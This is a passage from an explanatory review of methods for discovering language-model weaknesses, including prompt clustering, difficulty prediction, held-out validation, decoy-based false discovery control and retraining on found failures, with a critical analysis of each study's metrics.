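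The team then tested 17 models on the edited GSM8K questions and 16 on the edited puzzles, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

| Edit | Number of edits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits with the expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, made harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.8% | 70.9% |
| GSM8K, made easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% | 92.2% |
| BBH puzzles, made harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% | 77.6% |
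| BBH puzzles, made easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% | 85.5% |

Nearly every model's accuracy changed in the expected direction. Llama 3 8B's, for instance, rose from 43.1% to 94.1% on the GSM8K questions that had been made easier. The exceptions were mostly models that had answered few of the original questions correctly.

The "before" scores came from older runs, and the team reran the models only on the edited questions, so a difference in set-up could have shifted the results. It can't explain why accuracy fell on the questions made harder and rose on those made easier, but it may have exaggerated one change and reduced the other. Neutral edits, such as changing only the names, would have helped to measure this shift.

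Some of these edits barely change the text. The shopping problem with shirts has almost the same wording as the one without, so an embedding model would probably place the two very close together. If accuracy often differs this much within such pairs, a topic cluster can contain both easy and hard prompts even when they are nearly identical in subject and style.

### Difficulty for pupils

Many studies of difficulty prediction come from education, where difficulty means how often pupils get a question wrong. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the share of American pupils who correctly answered each of 631 school mathematics questions. Predictions from a regression model trained on embeddings from Word2Vec, an early word-embedding method, had correlations of 0.36, −0.04 and 0.30 with pupils' results in grades 4, 8 and 12. With embeddings from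 BERT, a later neural network for text, the correlations were 0.05, 0.03 and 0.21.

The BERT figures are weak evidence against embeddings, because the team didn't train a predictor on them for this task. Lugoloobi and Russell trained one on the hidden states of much larger models, and it predicted human difficulty well. Acquaye and colleagues did far better by having language models play pupils of different abilities. The combined answers of three Gemma models correlated with the real results at 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82.

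Difficulty for pupils also differs from difficulty for models. Several of the models that Acquaye and colleagues tested solved more than 90% of the questions, including many that pupils often missed. Some of these models were worse than weaker models at imitating pupils. A developer looking for a model's weaknesses should therefore measure difficulty from models' results, even if pupils' results are easier to obtain.

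In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) embedded 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. When they plotted the questions along the two directions in which the embeddings varied most, the three levels overlapped heavily. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the view that embeddings may not hold enough information to classify difficulty.

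The embeddings may still carry information about difficulty, even though the levels overlap in the plot. In the four-prompt example, a plot of the direction with the most variance would show almost only topic, although specificity determines every score. The overlap is a problem for clustering, however, because clustering depends mainly on the same high-variance directions. After training on about 1,000 of the questions, the small network ConvBERT correctly labelled the difficulty of 60% of the test questions, compared with about a third for guessing among the three levels. The text therefore contains usable information about difficulty. But training changed ConvBERT's representation, so its success doesn't show that the original embeddings held that information.

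### Learning the distance from results

A developer who already has some results can use them to redefine which prompts count as close. For example, *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) trains 100 decision trees to predict several models' scores from a prompt's features, which can be an ordinary embedding or simple text patterns. Each tree puts a prompt through a series of yes-or-no tests that ends at a leaf. Two prompts are close if they reach the same leaf in many trees.

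Training selects each test in a tree by how well it predicts scores, so a feature that varies little can still matter. In the four-prompt example, a tree could test whether the specificity coordinate is above 0.5. The two general prompts would then reach one leaf and the two specific prompts the other, whatever their topics.

To check such neighbours, *Routing Without Embeddings* measures how similarly M models score prompts i and j:

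S(i, j) = 1 − (1/M) Σ |rᵢₘ − rⱼₘ|, summed over the models,

where rᵢₘ is model m's score on prompt i, from 0 to 1. If four models score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on one prompt and 1, 1, 1 and 0 on another, the similarity is 0.75. The same check works for the nearest neighbours in an ordinary embedding, so a developer can compare the two directly.

A weakness profile concerns one model, so the developer may want to train on that model's results alone. *PredictaBoard* (2025) provides 492 baseline classifiers that predict from a prompt's text whether a particular model will succeed. They cover 41 models, four ways of embedding text and three types of classifier. Such a classifier can learn accidental patterns in the training prompts, so the developer has to check the resulting groups on held-out prompts.

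## Which groupings find weaknesses that hold up

A low cluster score is useful to a data team only if the model also does badly on new prompts of the same kind. Developers can check this with *held-out prompts*, which they set aside before forming any groups. Some studies that compare groupings have not included this check. The studies also measure success differently, from the number of low-scoring clusters to the recovery of known weaknesses.

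### Low scores that arise by chance

Suppose a developer searches 200 groups of 20 prompts each. In this invented example, the model's true pass rate is 45% on ten of the groups and 75% on the other 190. The developer flags every group in which the model passes 11 prompts or fewer. For a group with a true pass rate of 75%, the probability of such a result is

P(X ≤ 11) = Σ C(20, i) 0.75ⁱ 0.25²⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to 11,

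which is about 0.041. A 4.1% risk sounds small, but the developer takes it 190 times. The table gives the expected number of groups at each stage.

| Stage | Truly weak groups | Ordinary groups |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 10 | 190 |
| Flagged on the first 20 prompts | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Flagged again on 20 new prompts | 7.6 | 0.3 |

Nearly half of the groups flagged in the first round are *false discoveries*, groups that scored low by chance. Their average score of about 53% looks like a real weakness, but on new prompts they would average about 75%. The truly weak groups also look slightly worse than they are (42% instead of 45%), because the developer picked them for their low scores. Scoring the flagged groups again on new prompts removes nearly all the false discoveries and loses about one real weakness.

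A group can look weak by chance even in a tree built from text alone, because the developer still picks out the lowest scores. When results also shape the groups, as in FailureScope and TIDE, chance can also affect which prompts are grouped together. Near-duplicate prompts increase the risk.

### Counting low-scoring clusters

For each of 17 models, Bhuiya and colleagues took 500 scored prompts from UltraFeedback and built two trees, one by merging boxes with their own rule and one by merging vectors with Ward's method. Each tree contains 499 clusters, one for each merge. They then counted the clusters whose average score was at or below the 25th percentile. They did not test the clusters on held-out prompts.

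On average, the box trees contained 7.7% more of these weak clusters than the vector trees. The abstract's figure of 13.5% comes from adding up the number of weak clusters with at least two prompts, the number with at least three, and so on, so a weak cluster of s prompts counts s − 1 times.

| Count | Average change with boxes | Range over 17 models | Models with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weak cluster once | +7.7% | −9.3% to +42.9% | 5 |
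| Summed over minimum sizes | +13.5% | −29.7% to +63.4% | 4 |

Much of the 13.5% average gain comes from three models, Alpaca 7B, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, which each gained more than 50%. The other 14 models gained 4.3% on average. Some percentages are also based on few clusters. For example, the 42.9% gain for GPT-3.5 is consistent with a rise from 28 weak clusters to 40.

The summed count also depends on the shape of the tree. Suppose eight low-scoring prompts end up in one cluster. If they merge into pairs, then fours, then a group of eight, they contribute 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17 to the total. If they join one at a time, they form one cluster of each size from two to eight, and the same weakness contributes 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28. Box trees may well be more lopsided than Ward trees, because prompts with large boxes tend to join late, and this alone could raise the box trees' total.

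A bigger problem is that the count of weak clusters includes mislabeled ones, so a higher count doesn't mean better labels. The "romantic stories" cluster in the robot romance example would add one to the vector tree's total, even though its label is the kind of mistake that PROMPT2BOX should prevent.

The comparison also does not show whether the boxes or the merging rule made the difference, because both changed together. A vector tree built with complete linkage, which merges the two clusters with the smallest distance between their farthest members, would have been a closer match for a rule that favours small enclosing boxes.

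Bhuiya and colleagues also measured how similar the scores of neighbouring prompts were. Prompts with the same parent in a box tree had scores 12.9% closer together than random pairs did, compared with 9.3% in the vector trees. Boxes did better for 13 of the 17 models, but in both kinds of tree a neighbour's score was a poor predictor of a prompt's own score. Boxes trained without the linking examples did slightly better on this measure, at 13.2%, but were worse at finding weak clusters, with only 2.9% more than vectors found.

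The box trees' clearest advantage is still the link between depth and specificity. They score 70.0%, or 68.3% in a second version of the results, against 52.7% for vector trees. However, that test doesn't use the models' scores, so it can't show that any weakness is real.

### Scoring weak groups on held-out prompts

Chen and colleagues sampled 3,000 prompts from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, the BBH puzzles, the reading test DROP, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. They built TIDE's groups from half of the prompts and held out the other half for testing. They compared TIDE with EvalTree, SkillVerse, TextDiff and QualEval on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

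Their first measure is the *drop*, which is how far a model's accuracy in its weak groups falls below its overall accuracy. Their second, *rank consistency*, compares the order of the weak groups, from worst to least bad, on the two halves of the data. It uses Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of weak groups and d is the difference between a group's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order on both halves, and 0 means no relationship. The table averages the results over the combinations of model and benchmark.

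| Method | Rank consistency | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE | 0.89 | 12.9 |
| TextDiff | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| EvalTree | 0.39 | 5.9 |
| QualEval | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| SkillVerse | 0.23 | 1.0 |

TIDE had the largest drop in 18 of the 20 combinations. One exception was DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro, where the drop was 12.05 points with EvalTree and 1.43 with TIDE. But EvalTree's rank consistency there was 0.10, compared with 0.90 for TIDE. Chen and colleagues take the large drop and low consistency together as a sign that EvalTree's weak groups fit the prompts used to build them and don't carry over to new ones.

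That conclusion is too strong, because weak groups can change order and all remain weak. Suppose a model scores 82% overall, and its three weak groups score 60%, 62% and 64% on the first half of the prompts and 64%, 62% and 60% on the second. Rank consistency is −1, the lowest possible value, yet every group is still about 20 points below the overall score.

The drops also seem to come from the held-out half. Several are negative, including one of −1.80 for EvalTree, which could hardly happen on the prompts a method had used to pick its weak groups. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 12 points lower on new prompts from EvalTree's weak groups. A data team would probably learn more from those groups than from TIDE's.

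EvalTree was also at a disadvantage on rank consistency. Chen and colleagues ranked the weak groups from TextDiff and QualEval by accuracy on the first half, but ranked EvalTree's by the order in which it extracts its nodes. EvalTree works down from the top of its tree, so that order depends on a node's position and doesn't necessarily match how badly the model does there. A correlation near zero is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence of whether the weaknesses last.

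TIDE's larger drops are better evidence in its favour because they don't depend on any ranking, but its advantage varies a lot by benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, EvalTree had the larger average drop, 6.5 points against 5.2. TIDE's biggest lead was on the BBH puzzles, where its average drop was 24.8 points against 14.4. BBH is made up of separate tasks, such as closing brackets or sorting words, and many groups in TIDE's published BBH tree match one of these tasks. A developer who already has the task labels could form those groups without TIDE.

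### How much the rankings can show

Each value of rank consistency rests on few groups. With TIDE's default minimum of 100 prompts per group, 1,500 prompts can produce at most 15 final groups, and only those clearly below the overall score count as weak. Chen and colleagues don't report how many there were. (Their example tree for BBH has 31 final groups, which would take at least 3,100 prompts at that minimum, so some trees must have used different settings.)

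With five weak groups, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a score of 0.90, and a random order would do at least that well about 4% of the time. With four groups, a random order would score 0.80 or more one time in six. Chance can't explain why TIDE scored at least 0.70 in all 20 combinations, but the difference between 0.80 and 0.90 in any one combination means little.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of TIDE one at a time, helps to explain its results.

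| Version of TIDE | Rank consistency | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.94 | 13.59 |
| Random choice among the proposed rules | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| No penalty for uneven groups | 0.55 | 5.38 |
| No reward for consistent results within a model | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| No reward for gaps between models | 0.83 | 3.79 |

Choosing rules at random barely changed rank consistency, so TIDE's stable rankings don't come from using models' results. Group size probably matters more, since consistency fell sharply without the penalty for uneven groups. EvalTree can report groups of as few as five prompts, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from its lower consistency. Using models' results does seem to explain the size of the drops.

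Chen and colleagues also sorted MMLU-Pro questions with a tree built from MMLU, and vice versa. In both directions, all five models did worse in the weak groups than overall, by 1.6 to 11.7 points. The change of material is modest, since MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, but this is a stricter test than setting aside half of one benchmark.

Saban tested FailureScope on held-out models instead of held-out prompts. That shows whether the clusters are useful for a new model, but not whether a weakness extends to new prompts. No one has tested boxes in either way, and no study has compared PROMPT2BOX with TIDE on the same prompts. Bhuiya and colleagues compared their trees with vector trees they built, not with EvalTree or SkillVerse, which embed descriptions of skills instead of the prompts.

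### Recovering known failure patterns

A weakness can hold up on new prompts and still have a misleading name. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automatic methods produce the right names. The tests used mathematics and health questions from MMLU, labelled by subject, and 4,900 problems from MathCAMPS, labelled by school standard, such as a particular kind of equation. A label counted as a known failure pattern if at least a third of the model's answers under it were wrong.

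The team then gave four methods the tested model's errors without the labels. For *Direct* prompting, they gave GPT-4o all the failed questions and asked what the questions had in common. For D5, they also included questions that the tested model answered correctly. IntegrAI clusters embeddings and refines each cluster's description by comparing it with similar questions outside the cluster. Mapper Graphs links overlapping clusters of embeddings and merges those where errors concentrate.

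Another language model, o3-mini, compared the resulting descriptions with each known pattern and scored the best match from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its scores agreed closely with a person's. The range below includes tests in which the methods were also given the model's written reasoning, but the average excludes them.

| Method | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.6 | 2.17 to 4.47 |
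| Mapper Graphs | 3.2 | 1.67 to 4.53 |
| D5 | 3.0 | 1.33 to 3.43 |
| IntegrAI | 2.9 | 2.40 to 3.25 |

Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions and found that those scoring 4 usually had enough detail to be useful, while those scoring 3 often lacked something important. Direct prompting came near 4 in several tests, but IntegrAI never scored above 3.25. Mapper Graphs also clusters embeddings and scored highest of all, so the results don't show that clustering embeddings always fails.

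The two highest scores, 4.53 for Mapper Graphs and 4.47 for Direct, came from MMLU mathematics. All five mathematics subjects were failure patterns, so a method could have scored well by listing the subjects without finding where the errors were. On the health questions, where only two subjects were failure patterns, Mapper Graphs scored 1.67 and Direct 3.50. Each test had between one and seven known patterns, so a single good or bad match could move the average considerably.

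The main problem for the dispute about specificity is that the known patterns were themselves subjects and school standards. The methods' scores sometimes fell when they were also given the model's reasoning, as when D5's score for Claude 3 Opus dropped from 3.33 to 2.42. Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions in such cases and found more statements about the problems' complexity or number of steps, and fewer about mathematical concepts. Some of the statements about complexity and steps may have correctly explained why the model failed, but the scoring treated them as poor matches, so a method that correctly attributed failures to demanding prompts would do badly on this test.

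The test also doesn't penalize false patterns, so a method that proposed many weaknesses, most of them wrong, could still score well if a few matched the known ones.

People can misapply even an accurate name. In the same study, 20 people judged whether to use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 MMLU questions, read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, but on questions about moral scenarios the share of correct judgements fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people matched those questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A data team has to make the same kind of judgement when it reads "writing romantic stories" on a weakness profile and decides which prompts to collect.

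### Checking patterns against shuffled decoys

Held-out prompts reduce false discoveries, and a developer can estimate how many false discoveries to expect before using held-out prompts. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure, JANUS, that does both. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the prompts, such as whether a question is long, and tests them in three steps.

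1. **Measure.** On half of the prompts, JANUS computes each property's *lift*, the error rate on prompts with the property minus the error rate on prompts without it.
2. **Compare with decoys.** JANUS makes *decoys* by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the prompts. A decoy has no real connection with the errors, so its lift shows how large a difference chance can produce.
3. **Confirm.** JANUS recomputes the lift of each surviving property on the other half. It reports a property only if the difference has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

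In the second step, JANUS needs a threshold for the size of the lift. For any possible threshold, it estimates the share of false discoveries as

(L / K) × D / R,

where L is the number of properties, K is the number of decoys, D is how many decoys pass and R is how many properties pass. With ten properties and 200 decoys, if six properties and eight decoys pass, the estimate is (10/200) × 8/6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%.

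Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions with a built-in difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions required one lookup, from a project to its code, and others three. The error rate was 7.5% with one lookup and 65% with three. JANUS confirmed this pattern, four closely related ones, and a sixth in which errors were less common when the necessary rows came late in the tables. All 160 questions concerned the same kind of document, so a developer who grouped them by topic could easily have missed the effect of the extra lookups.

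JANUS tested seven properties on MuSiQue, which has questions that combine several facts, and 41 on LongBench v2, which has questions about long texts. It confirmed none of them. SliceLine, a program that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates, did find candidates, including a LongBench group with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall.

A separate analysis of LongBench shows how such findings can disappear. Of 34 properties, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points in either direction on the first half of the prompts. Only one of them, having a text that mentioned many names and other entities, stood out from the decoys. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest on the first half, but the difference was only 5 points on the second half.

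### What the decoy audit can miss

Decoys are one way to correct for *multiple comparisons*, the problem that testing many candidates produces some striking results by chance. The standard way is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It gives each property a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the property had nothing to do with the errors. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most q × r / L, and keeps the first r properties. L is the number of properties tested, and q is the intended limit on the average share of false discoveries.

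With q at 10%, this procedure selected the same six patterns as JANUS in the table-lookup test and none on the public benchmarks. It also raised fewer false alarms. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the LongBench errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg followed by the same check on the second half. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced JANUS's rate from about 8% to 3.7%. A developer who can compute p-values has little reason to prefer decoys.

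Both approaches need a lot of data. In simulations with samples as small as those from the public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. For JANUS to find a real pattern 80% of the time, the difference had to be about 36 points with MuSiQue's sample size and 46 points with LongBench's. The lack of confirmed patterns on the public benchmarks therefore doesn't rule out weaknesses that a data team would want to fix.

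A formula in the same paper roughly estimates how many prompts a developer would need. Suppose the error rate is 40% outside a group and 55% inside it, and half of the prompts belong to the group. For an 80% chance of passing the final check alone, the developer needs about 280 held-out prompts. If only a tenth of the prompts belong to the group, the number rises to about 780. Narrow groups, such as demanding requests within one subject, therefore take the most prompts to confirm.

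The auditor must also finalize the list of properties before looking at the errors in either half. This is easy for specificity labels or topic clusters, since both come from the text of the prompts. Groups that a developer formed by looking at results need another set of prompts that is in neither half.

The list can't stay fixed when a language-model agent runs the search and chooses each new test after seeing earlier results. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) compares such agents with and without a 10% limit on false discoveries. These limits protect against chance but not against bad scoring. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), which controls false discoveries when comparing a model before and after a change, warns that the model judging the differences is still noisy. If a grader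 marks every long answer down, prompts that call for long answers will look like a weakness no matter how many held-out tests are run.

### Retraining on the findings

Developers look for weaknesses so they can fix them, so a direct test of a weakness profile is to collect training data based on it and see whether training on that data improves the model. EvalTree passed this kind of test on mathematics and code. Neither Bhuiya and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues retrained a model on their findings.

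*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new questions with checkable answers and concentrates on areas where the tested model keeps failing. The system embeds each failed question together with a description of the error, so that failures aren't grouped by topic alone. When the researchers trained two models on the failures they had found, both models improved on test questions chosen to be error-prone, while their performance on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The gains levelled off after 150 to 200 examples.

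This shows that the failures were useful for training, but not that the groups or their names were right, because a model might improve just as much from the same failures without any grouping. Huang and colleagues also report that their system finds more clusters of failures than existing benchmarks do, but a high count may mostly mean that a model fails often. Across their 12 models, the number of clusters correlated with the error rate at 0.86.

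A developer could settle the dispute over the robot romance by training one copy of the model on more romantic stories and another on the same number of prompts with many requirements, taken from subjects other than fiction. If the second copy did better on new robot romances, a data team guided by the name "romantic stories" would have collected the wrong prompts.
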